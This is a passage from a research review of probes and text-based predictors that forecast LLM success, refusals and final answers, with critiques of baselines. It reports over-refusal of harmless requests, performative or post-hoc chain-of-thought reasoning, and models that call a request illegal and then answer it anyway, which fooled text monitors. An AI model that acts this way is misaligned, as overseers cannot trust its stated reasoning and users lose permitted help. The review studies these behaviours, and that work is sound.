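In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would solve a problem and compared their probes with two text-only baselines. The probes used activations from the last few tokens of the prompt, where the chat format marks the start of the model's turn. They chose the layer and token using validation data. One baseline used only the number of words in the question, and the other used TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word occurs in it and gives more weight to words that are rare in other texts.

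For most of the mathematics tests, the models answered each problem five times, and success meant a correct majority answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 0.845 with the probe, 0.761 with TF-IDF and 0.68 with question length. The probe led TF-IDF by more on GSM8K (0.784 to 0.568). For programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, success meant at least one correct program in five attempts. The probe did slightly better than TF-IDF for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B (0.90 to 0.84) and slightly worse for a distilled DeepSeek model (0.81 to 0.83).

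GPT-OSS-20B lets users set how much it reasons before it answers. From low to high effort, its accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's average AUROC over three sets of problems fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Replacing the linear probe with a small nonlinear network raised the average at high effort to 0.76. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the information about success is still present with extended reasoning but is harder for a linear probe to extract. The results for the individual sets of problems are less consistent. AMC and AIME are American school competitions, and AIME is the harder of the two.

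| Problems | Number in test | Linear, low effort | Linear, medium | Linear, high | Nonlinear, high | TF-IDF, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 | 0.823 | 0.783 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.610 | 0.627 |
| AIME | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.858 | 0.339 |
| Average of these three | | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.625 |

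Effort made no difference on MATH, by far the largest of the three sets in the average. About four fifths of the fall in the average comes from AIME, which has 30 test problems. The model solved 28 of them at high effort, so the AUROC there depends entirely on how the probe ranked the two failures. The nonlinear probe's recovery comes from the same two problems, since it did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K.

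GSM8K and AMC are better evidence of a real decline, because the probe's AUROC fell by about 0.09 and 0.10 on much larger sets. But TF-IDF's AUROC also fell on both. On AMC it went from 0.692 to 0.625, so the probe's lead shrank only from 0.10 to 0.07. Most of the decline on these problems therefore seems to have little to do with how the model encodes its chances of success. A model that reasons for longer solves most of the recognisably hard problems, and its remaining failures are harder for any method to predict from the question.

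The AMC problems also have difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes ranked the problems by human difficulty quite well, with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, where 1 is a perfect ranking. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to rank problems by the model's own success rate, the correlation was only 0.40 to 0.64. Part of this gap may be noise, since they estimated GPT-OSS-20B's success rate from five attempts per problem. Even so, the probes trained on the model's success rate predicted its failures better than the human ratings did at every level of effort.

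Lugoloobi and colleagues used the forecasts to decide which of five options should answer each question. The options were two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at its three levels of effort. If pᵢ is the forecast probability that option i succeeds and cᵢ its average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, the router picks the option with the highest value of

pᵢ − λcᵢ

where a larger λ puts more weight on saving money. On MATH, one setting of the router got 92.1% right for $12.56, while GPT-OSS-20B at high effort got 92.0% right for $40.00. This is the saving of about 70% that the paper reports.

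Much of the saving needs no probe. Always using GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort got 91.4% right for $11.78, while another setting of the router got 91.7% right for $10.35, or 12% less. On GSM8K, the cheap Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone did as well as the best model, so the router brought no improvement. On 30 AIME problems from 2025, the router matched the best option at about a third lower cost. A user would also have to choose λ without seeing the test results.

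### Can a probe foresee a wrong answer?

Ashok and May also tried to predict whether the target would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, and their probes did hardly better than chance. They suggest that a probe can't detect an error if the model's activations contain no information about it. This seems to contradict Lugoloobi and colleagues, whose probes predicted failure with an AUROC of around 0.85 on MATH.

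The target model and the amount of training data don't explain the difference. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested the same Llama-3.1-8B on open trivia questions and predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.80. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on 6,000 MATH problems, while Ashok and May used up to 50,000 examples per dataset.

The two-option format is a more likely cause. A model that doesn't know the answer guesses right half the time, so the labels are partly random. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions for this reason. Lucky guesses alone can't reduce the result to chance, though. Suppose a model knows the answer to 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest, so it gets 80% right. A probe that perfectly separates knowing from guessing would have an AUROC of 0.875.

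Having only two options also causes a problem specific to linear probes. The model is wrong if it picks A when B is correct, or B when A is correct. Even if the activations contained both the coming choice and the correct option, no weighted sum of the two could separate right answers from wrong ones. A linear probe would have to rely on signs of doubt or difficulty instead. These may have been weak in the datasets Ashok and May used, whereas MATH ranges from easy exercises to very hard problems.

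Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, got results that fit this explanation. They used random forests, which can combine features nonlinearly, to predict errors on MMLU questions with all four options. The AUROC was 0.74 for Llama-3-8B and ranged from 0.58 to 0.74 for the other five models. However, they read the activations at the first token of the answer, not at the end of the prompt, and their models answered without explaining first. No study in this group has put the same questions to the same model in both formats, which would be the direct test.

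The labels also differ. Lugoloobi and colleagues use a majority vote over five attempts, which is less affected by chance than a single answer. Ashok and May call their failed attempt near random but give no figures, so the size of the disagreement is unclear.

### What a probe picks up

A probe may predict failure because the activations contain information about the model's own abilities or about the question's topic, length or difficulty. Difficulty is a good basis for a forecast, but a classifier that uses only the text may then do just as well. The table compares the AUROC of several probes with that of a text-only classifier.

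| Target | Questions | Probe | Text only | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 0.804 | 0.852 (embedding) | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | which country a city is in, after training on TriviaQA | 0.732 | 0.663 (embedding) | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
| Llama-3.3-70B | the same city questions, after training on TriviaQA | 0.880 | 0.672 (embedding) | Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues |
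| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 0.845 | 0.761 (TF-IDF) | Lugoloobi and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | LiveCodeBench | 0.90 | 0.84 (TF-IDF) | Lugoloobi and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B | LiveCodeBench | 0.881 | 0.657 (length) | Di Cicco |

The embedding in the first three rows is a vector that a separate OpenAI model computes from the question. On trivia, a classifier using this vector beat the probe for five of the six targets. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied both to other kinds of factual question, the probe almost always did better. This suggests that the embedding classifier had learned which trivia topics the model often gets wrong, while the probe had learned a more general signal, such as how familiar a name is to the model. After training on trivia, neither could predict success on GSM8K, where the probes' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.60. Probes trained on GSM8K did much better,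 so the activations probably encode success at factual recall and success at arithmetic differently.

How good a probe looks depends heavily on the baseline. Di Cicco's probe looks far better than prompt length, and it still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed everything in the activations that varied linearly with length. But TF-IDF reached 0.84 on the same kind of programming task in the study by Lugoloobi and colleagues. The scores aren't directly comparable because the models and definitions of success differ, but the words in a prompt may well explain much of the probe's performance that length does not. Di Cicco also cut off every answer after 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly be predicting which tasks need long programs.

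Poorly chosen questions can also make a probe look good. If they mix well-known facts with events after the model's training, a classifier can do well just by detecting mentions of 2025. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, added obscure older facts to break the link between a question's date and whether the model can answer it, and compared each probe with the best of four text-only baselines. For Qwen3-1.7B, the activations improved the prediction of correct answers by 2.4 percentage points over all questions, but made it 2.5 points worse among the obscure ones. Even a useless probe would come out slightly ahead on average, because Kazei compares the best of 29 layers with the best of only four baselines. The activations added more to the prediction of refusals.

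Llama-3.2-3B gave a very different result, with a gain of 21 to 25 points on two sets of trivia questions. Kazei points out that Meta trained the Llama 3 models to refuse questions they would otherwise answer confidently but incorrectly, and found no equivalent in the published reports on Qwen3. How well a probe predicts whether a model will answer correctly may therefore depend on the model's training.

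Text-only baselines are hard to outperform once the model has begun its answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that a TF-IDF classifier did about as well as a probe when both had access to the first 48 tokens. According to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), ten simple features of a finished answer predict its correctness at least as well as hidden activations do.

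Another safeguard is a *control task*, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. The researcher gives each word a random label and trains the same probe on these labels. Because the labels are random, any success comes from the probe's capacity to memorise. For whole prompts, the researcher can shuffle the recorded outcomes among the prompts and retrain the probe. If it still does better on new prompts than always guessing the most common outcome, information is leaking from the training set into the test set.

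Even a probe that passes these tests may not have found a plan. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) looked for a plan directly by asking Gemma-4-31B to choose between two routes in a small network described in the prompt. A probe used the activations just before the answer to predict a place on the route the model would not take. In the first version of the task, that place always had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have identified it without detecting any planning. After Sion corrected this, the probe identified the right place in both versions of a map in 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with about 2.8% for random guessing. A classifier that used seven features of the text and the model's choice reached 19.5%. The probe's failure doesn't rule out that the model considers both routes, since another probe might have detected this. Even a successful probe wouldn't have proved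 it, because activations can contain information that the model never uses. Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing the activations and checking whether the choice changes.

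## Forecasting refusals before the first token

It is often easier to predict whether a model will refuse a request than whether it will answer correctly, because a refusal doesn't depend on facts that the model may lack. Developers train models to refuse certain kinds of request, so the request itself is strong evidence. Unless the model reasons first, a refusal normally appears in its opening words, so the activations should contain most of what determines it by the end of the prompt. This fits the results of Ashok and May, whose probes had much higher coverage on malicious requests than on multiple-choice questions.

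### Signs in the first word

The pass that reads the prompt also produces the probabilities for the first token of the response. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building dialogue systems, reports these probabilities for Llama-3-8B. On harmful requests, the token "I" had an average probability of 0.95, because most of the model's refusals begin with it. On harmless requests, the top token was "Here", with a probability of 0.26.

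Kainan and Zychlinski (2025), in *Do Stop Me Now*, built a classifier that compares a new chat's first-token probabilities with those of about 3,000 labelled chats and assigns the most common label among the three nearest. For refusals, they report an F1 score of at least 0.997 on five open models and 0.987 on GPT-4o, which returns only its 20 highest probabilities. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged chats that are refusals) and recall (the share of refusals that the classifier flags).

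These scores may overstate how well the classifier predicts refusals. Kainan and Zychlinski labelled prompts by which collection they came from, not by how the tested model responded. Every prompt from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, counted as a refusal even if the model answered it, and prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, counted as normal chat. The classifier may have learned only to tell the two collections apart.

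The method's apparent mistakes are better evidence that first-token probabilities reflect whether the model is about to decline, even for reasons unrelated to harm. Some Alpaca prompts had first-token probabilities close to those of refused prompts, and most of these asked for something impossible, such as translating "the sentence below" when there was no sentence. A request for a cake recipe also moved closer to the refused prompts when the model had instructions not to give that recipe.

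Watching the middle layers for a refusal word would save little computation, because the word appears late. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) applied the logit lens to 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. The word "sorry" was not the top token in any of them at layer 18, and was the top token in all of them only by layer 23.

### Predicting from the prompt text

The predictors that need the least compute don't run the target model. Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, made an early attempt with ChatGPT. They labelled 1,706 of its responses by hand and trained a classifier to recognise refusals from the response, with 96.5% accuracy. They used it to label the responses to 10,000 questions from the website Quora, and trained a second classifier to predict those labels from the questions alone. On 985 hand-labelled questions, this second classifier, which used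 the small language model BERT, was right 75.9% of the time. A simple logistic regression on words and short phrases reached 73.9%.

Reuter and Schulze sampled 400 sincere questions and 600 "insincere" ones, meant to provoke or offend. ChatGPT complied with 93% of the first group and 53% of the second. A baseline that always predicts compliance would therefore have been right about 69% of the time, only seven points less than BERT.

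Refusals are hard to predict partly because a single word can change the outcome. ChatGPT told a joke about men but refused to tell one about women. The line between refusing and complying was also unclear. Of the 646 responses that Reuter and Schulze counted as refusals, only 346 were outright rejections. In most of the others, ChatGPT answered a more acceptable question instead or disputed something the question took for granted. Reuter and Schulze also expected ChatGPT's random sampling to limit any predictor's accuracy, but doubted that theirs was good enough to reach that limit.

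### Asking the model in advance

A model can also forecast its own refusals. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse a given request and how confident they were, from 1 to 5. He then sent the same request in a fresh conversation and compared the response with the forecast. The 300 requests covered ten sensitive topics, and each had two paraphrases. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for all requests, then by how often the model actually refused the three wordings.

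| Actual refusal rate | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 93.0 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 80.0 |
| 0–20% | 93.8 | 98.8 | 96.4 | 68.7 |
| 20–40% | 75.0 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 55.6 |
| 60–80% | 75.0 | 78.8 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
| 80–100% | 100 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 98.9 |

The accuracy in the middle rows is less impressive than it appears. With three wordings, a refusal rate between 20% and 40% normally means one refusal out of three, so always forecasting the more common outcome would be right 67% of the time. GPT-5.2 did about that well, and the Claude models did roughly ten points better. These rows also contain few requests, 18 for Llama and 75 for GPT-5.2.

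Gondil collected three responses per request, which can only give refusal rates of 0, 33, 67 or 100%. The experiment could therefore hardly have found requests that a model refuses 40% to 60% of the time. Gondil found almost none and concludes that such requests are rare, but testing this would take many more responses per request.

Gondil had also sorted the requests into five levels of harm in advance. Sonnet 4 made more forecasting errors on "likely harmful" requests (20.7%) than on "borderline" ones (9.0%), because the models refused 57% of the likely harmful requests but only 0.3% of the borderline ones. The paper doesn't make clear which models these two refusal rates cover. If they hold for Sonnet 4, and it refused all the clearly harmful requests and none of the safe ones, then forecasting a refusal for every request in the two most harmful levels would be right about 93% of the time,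 the same as Sonnet 4's own score. Its forecasts may therefore reflect a good sense of what is harmful, which another model or a person could also have, rather than special access to its own behaviour.

Llama's low score comes mostly from a bias. It forecast refusals for nearly a third of the requests that it consistently answered. Gondil separates bias from the ability to tell requests apart with a measure from psychology,

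d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of actual refusals that the model forecast, F is the share of answered requests for which it wrongly forecast a refusal, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 is chance. Llama's was 3.29, slightly above Sonnet 4.5's 3.25, so a better threshold might make its forecasts far more accurate.

Llama's stated confidence doesn't identify its more accurate forecasts. Its most confident forecasts, 79% of the total, were right 76.3% of the time, which is below its overall accuracy. Sonnet 4.5's most confident forecasts, 85% of its total, were right 98.3% of the time.

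The choice of model affects accuracy less than how one counts partial refusals, in which a model declines one thing and offers another. Gondil counted them as refusals. When he counted only full refusals, accuracy changed by 15 to 32 points for the Claude and GPT models, falling to 56.8% for GPT-5.2. It stayed at 79.7% for Llama, which rarely gives partial refusals.

### Reading the activations

A probe on the prompt activations can use information that is not obvious from the text. Kazei measured how much this helps predict refusals caused by missing knowledge. Qwen3-1.7B declined to answer 147 of 784 factual questions and answered 402 incorrectly. The probe separated these two groups with an AUROC of 0.944 and was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than TF-IDF, the best text-only baseline. This gain was much larger than the gain for predicting correct answers.

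All 147 refusals concerned events after the model's training data ended. On questions about such recent events alone, the probe led by 9.6 points. For Gemma 2 2B, the lead across all questions was 16.3 points. For Llama 3.2 3B, it was 2.2 points, which is within the variation between test splits. However, that model refused 97.5% of the recent questions it failed to answer correctly, so there were few invented answers to distinguish from refusals. On two sets of trivia questions, a probe for refusals in the same model gained 18 to 25 points.

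The comparison leaves out every question the model answered correctly. In practice, nobody would know in advance which questions those are, so prediction would be harder.

Kazei also passed the weights of the Qwen3-1.7B probe through the model's output matrix to see what the probe detects. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as", and nearly all the refusals began with "As of my knowledge cutoff", so the probe largely predicts the opening words. Such an opening doesn't always lead to a refusal. Three of the 30 wrong answers he examined began that way, and when he forced this kind of opening on the same questions, only about a third of the responses became refusals.

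None of these studies compared text, self-report and activations on the same requests. Reuter and Schulze's 76% and Sonnet 4.5's 95.7% come from different models and very different questions, so we can't use them to judge which kind of predictor is better.

### Borderline requests and over-refusal

Models also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Maskey, Dras and Naseem studied this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026). They gave the model legitimate tasks with alarming content, such as judging the sentiment of the question "How to kill a person?" or translating a question about making chlorine gas. They also gave it directly harmful requests, and used GPT-4o to classify the responses.

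For each layer, researchers averaged the model's activation vectors over the prompts it refused and subtracted the average over the harmless prompts it answered. For harmful requests, the difference pointed in nearly the same direction whatever the task. At layer 11 of 32, scoring prompts by how far their activations lay along this direction separated refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones almost completely.

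For over-refusals, the difference was much smaller and its direction changed with the task. At layer 17, the average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). At layer 12, the activations clustered by task, and the translation requests the model refused lay among those it answered. Some of the variation between tasks may be noise, because small differences between averages are hard to estimate.

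A probe trained only on clearly harmful and clearly harmless prompts would probably learn the shared direction and miss many over-refusals. Maskey and colleagues didn't test this directly, but they did show that an easy test can be misleading. A probe that distinguished over-refusals from refusals of harmful requests was almost perfect from the first layer, where the model has done very little processing. They acknowledge that this probe may have picked up differences in wording between the datasets. A probe that separated over-refused from answered prompts improved more gradually and did best in the middle layers.

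A harder test uses prompts that look alike but get different responses. These could come from XSTest, a benchmark of similarly worded safe and unsafe requests. The labels would have to record whether the target model refused each prompt, because it may refuse a safe one.

### When the model reasons first

A reasoning model's first token is a poor predictor of whether it will refuse. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that words such as "Okay" and "Alright" become the top predictions in the last layers whether or not the model goes on to give a harmful answer. Kainan and Zychlinski avoided this problem by inserting an empty chain of thought, so that the next token began the response. But this method predicts how the model behaves without reasoning, which may differ from its normal behavior.

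Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether the chain of thought affects whether a model refuses. They had each of four open models write five chains of thought for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, then sampled five responses per chain. An automatic grader scored every response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the prompt alone determined the outcome, scores would vary no more between chains than within a single chain.

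In all four models, the scores varied less once the chain was fixed. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was 0.003. Part of the reduction is automatic, because a set of five scores tends to have a lower standard deviation than a set of 25 even if the chain makes no difference. But that can't explain why the standard deviation fell from about 0.5 to almost zero for some prompts. For those prompts, some chains nearly always led to refusal and others nearly always to compliance.

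To find where in the chain the outcome is determined, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 such prompts per model, cut the chains off after each sentence, and generated ten new continuations from each point. For a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. On a prompt about identity theft, the model refused in all 15 runs when the chain began with a statement that "someone is asking me" how to do it. When the chain instead began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might", the average compliance score was 0.98. The same openings had similar effects on a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, whose developers trained it to reason about safety rules, the outcome emerged more gradually. These prompts were selected because the outcome depended so much on the chain, and for many others the model always refuses.

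When the same prompt can produce different kinds of response, sampling limits the accuracy of any forecast made before the chain of thought begins. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such prompts are by sampling ten responses per prompt from four reasoning models on six kinds of behaviour, including refusal. Depending on the model and behaviour, 23% to 88% of prompts produced more than one kind of response.

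They then trained linear probes on activations at the end of each sentence to predict how likely the behaviour was from that point on. For refusal, the probes identified the more likely outcome with up to 91% accuracy. The test included sentences from late in the chain of thought and from the final answer, where the outcome may already be visible, so this result is not a forecast from the prompt.

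Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, used a linear probe to predict whether s1.1-7B, a model fine-tuned for mathematical and scientific reasoning, would refuse harmful requests. The probe's F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from about 50 before the chain of thought began to between 75 and 80 at its end. In their main comparison, which used complete but short chains, the probe scored 69 and the best text-based monitors scored about 52, while random guessing at the overall refusal rate scored 27. The text misled the monitors because the model sometimes wrote that a request was illegal and then answered it anyway.

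Even a strong refusal signal midway through the reasoning can be misleading. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to track how strongly a model's activations pointed towards refusal. In models that do badly on safety benchmarks, the score stayed about as high as in safer models for much of the reasoning, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the response. Anyone forecasting from the earlier scores would have wrongly predicted refusals.

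## How early a reasoning model's final answer can be read

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and by the 2N rule each of them takes as much arithmetic as a token of the answer. If someone can read the answer after a fifth of the chain of thought, the model can stop there. A prediction made partway also has more to go on than one made from the prompt alone, because the model has already done some of the reasoning and the software has already made the random draws for those tokens.

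### Three ways to read the answer partway

A probe can read the activations of the chain so far. Chains differ in length and the useful information may sit at any token, so researchers use an *attention probe*, which takes a weighted average over all the tokens. If h_t is the activation vector at token t in some layer, the probe computes a weight for each token and a score for each answer option k:

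a_t = e^(u·h_t) / Σ_s e^(u·h_s)

score_k = Σ_t a_t (v_k·h_t)

Training adjusts the vector u, which sets how much each token counts, and the vectors v_k, which measure how strongly each token indicates option k. If three tokens have u·h values of 0, 0 and 3, the third gets 91% of the weight.

*Forced answering* cuts off the target model's chain of thought, adds the end-of-reasoning marker and the first words of an answer, and lets the model complete the answer. This requires no training and works for answers of any form, whereas a multiple-choice probe can only output one of its options. But chains don't normally break off mid-thought, so the model may answer differently than it would have if it had stopped by itself.

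A second language model, called a monitor, can also read the chain and predict the target's final answer. It doesn't need the target's activations, but it can use only the information in the text.

### Recall questions and hard science questions

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared all three methods on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. It used four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the model's own final answer, so the results measure fidelity.

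The best attention probe for DeepSeek-R1 correctly predicted the model's final answer 88.0% of the time on new MMLU-Redux questions, averaged over all positions in the chain of thought. Boppana and colleagues picked the best layer by its test score, which makes this figure slightly too high. A linear probe that read only one token at a time reached 31.9%. An attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.2%, which is about chance.

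The linear probe had to work at any token of a long chain, and it apparently failed because most tokens don't carry the answer in a consistent form. Ashok and May's linear probes predicted many multiple-choice answers, but they always read the same position, the end of the prompt.

On MMLU-Redux, the attention probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor could not identify the answer until later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three were much less accurate at first and improved gradually. Averaged over the chain, the probe matched 67.8% of DeepSeek-R1's answers on GPQA-Diamond and 50.7% of GPT-OSS-120B's. Boppana and colleagues trained the probes only on MMLU-Redux, which could have lowered these scores, but forced answering, which needs no training, also improved gradually. They conclude that the reasoning on easy recall questions is often "performative",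 meaning the model keeps writing as if it were undecided when its answer is already readable.

They measured how differently the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose along the chain, where 0 means that both rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions is smaller for that model.

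The comparison is somewhat unfair to the monitor, because Boppana and colleagues told it not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" until the text showed a clear preference. DeepSeek-R1 gets most MMLU-Redux questions right, so a capable second model that simply answered them would match most of its answers without reading any of its reasoning. The probe's early success does show that the answer is available early, but much of that accuracy could be achieved without DeepSeek-R1's activations.

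Larger models' answers can be read earlier. Boppana and colleagues trained probes on four smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The probes' average accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose from 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 73% for the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 88% for DeepSeek-R1. This is probably because larger models store more facts and rely less on the chain of thought.

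The wording of a chain partly indicates whether the answer is still open. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 chains, the probe was at least 90% confident in one option from beginning to end. In these chains, the model corrected or reconsidered something less than half as often as in the others. But these steps did not reliably occur near jumps in the probe's confidence, so a "wait" in the text is a poor guide to when the answer changes.

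### The sentence that settles the answer

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a model's answer becomes stable. They cut each chain after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence in it. They call the sentence that brings the largest rise in confidence the *commitment boundary*. For example, if confidence is 0.20 with no reasoning and then 0.25, 0.30, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95 after successive sentences, the boundary is the third sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B's chains on competition problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually appeared suddenly.

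The position of the boundary depended mostly on the model. Gemma-4-26B reached it after 13% to 23% of the chain, depending on the set of problems, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Boppana and colleagues found that difficulty mattered most, but the two results may not conflict. Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning, and such questions are probably the main reason answers on MMLU-Redux are readable so early.

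Before the boundary, forced answering often produced one or more confident but temporary answers, any of which would be a wrong prediction of the final answer. Chains with such answers averaged 688 tokens in GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 306 for chains that went straight to the final answer. In repeated attempts at the same problem, the model tended to go through the same temporary answers.

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed numbers by up to 5 in GPT-OSS-20B's chains on 2025 AIME problems and made the model answer again. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed the text after it, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole chain and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs.

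The two conditions aren't equivalent, because the second leaves an intact derivation for the model to use. Changing half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs. The later text is therefore usually redundant, but it can still affect the answer.

### Stopping the reasoning early

Forcing an answer after every sentence takes too much computation to be a practical way to reduce it. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained an attention probe on activations from the ends of recent sentences to predict whether the model has no answer yet, a temporary one or its final one. When the probe predicts "final" for several sentences in a row, the software stops the chain and forces an answer once. Boppana and colleagues use a simpler rule, stopping when the probe's confidence is high enough and outputting the option it predicts.

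The table shows the trade-off. ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles. The last column gives accuracy as a share of the model's accuracy with its full chain.

| Model | Questions | When the software stops | Tokens saved | Accuracy kept | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | probe 95% confident | 68% | 97% | Boppana and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | probe 80% confident | 50% | 97% | Boppana and colleagues |
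| GPT-OSS-20B | MATH-500 | one "final" prediction | 39% | 89% | Scalena and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MATH-500 | five in a row | 26% | 98% | Scalena and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ZebraLogic | two in a row | 6% | 89% | Scalena and colleagues |

The headline figures differ from these. Boppana and colleagues report savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. Scalena and colleagues report chains up to 55% shorter. In one case with a 55% reduction, Gemma-4-26B on MATH-500, the probe fired before the boundary in 16% of chains and never fired in another 25%.

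Cutting every chain at the same fraction of its length did worse than using the probe on all four sets of problems. On MATH-500, cutting at a fixed fraction lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 80% to as low as 57%. The probe was trained only on MATH-500, so it must detect something that also occurs in logic puzzles and science questions. On ZebraLogic, however, using the probe saved very little computation and still lowered the model's accuracy by 11 percentage points.

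All of these measure accuracy, so they don't show how often a shortened chain leads to the same answer as the full one.

In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) shortened the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B without a probe, by ending it after a fixed number of tokens. With a limit of 256 tokens, the model kept at least 95% of its accuracy on both 200 GSM8K problems and 200 MATH-500 problems. The MATH-500 result is uncertain, because the confidence interval for the number of tokens needed runs from 256 to 4,096. The model may also have kept working on the problem in its written answer, which the limit did not cover.

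### Answers readable before the reasoning starts

If an answer can be read at the start of a chain of thought, the model may have reached it while reading the prompt. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These are ordinary chat models that reason when prompted to. The tasks were two-choice questions, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism or whether a statement about sport is plausible. Their probe read the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, using the difference between the average activations for the two answers.

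The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B. For the last column, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct answers per task, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and checked how often the model then gave a different answer.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's AUROC | Answers changed by the ellipsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% |
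| Acceptable behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% |
| Plausible sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% |

The probe did worst where reasoning helped most, as one would expect if the model works out those answers in its chain of thought. For the other four models, AUROC was also lowest on logical deduction, between 0.69 and 0.78.

On the sports task, the probe predicted the model's final answers well from the prompt, yet the model changed half of its correct answers when it had to answer without the reasoning. A probe can therefore predict the final answer at a point where the model would give a different one if forced to answer, so the two methods can give different estimates of how early an answer exists.

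These probes predicted the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got only 67% of the anachronism questions right with reasoning, so a predictor that always gave the correct answer would have matched the model's answers 67% of the time. The probe's AUROC was 0.988, which is too high for a predictor that detected only the correct answer.

An early answer can still change. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning on the anachronism task with a version that pointed to the wrong option, the models switched to that option in 52% to 78% of cases. The probe predicts the answer the model will give after its normal reasoning, which may differ from its answer when that reasoning is replaced.

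Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, predicted whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. On two benchmarks, a linear probe had an AUROC above 0.90 for both models before the first token of reasoning. Some prompts list no tools, so part of the probe's performance may come from information that is obvious from the text.

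The AUROC fell about 5% of the way into the chain and returned to nearly 1 by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that it fell because thinking introduces uncertainty. Another possible reason is that their probe read only one token at a time while the information was still present at other tokens, as it seems to have been for DeepSeek-R1. The probe's prediction before the reasoning agreed with its prediction at the end in more than 80% of cases, so the model may still have changed its answer in a fair number of cases.

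### Steering the answer

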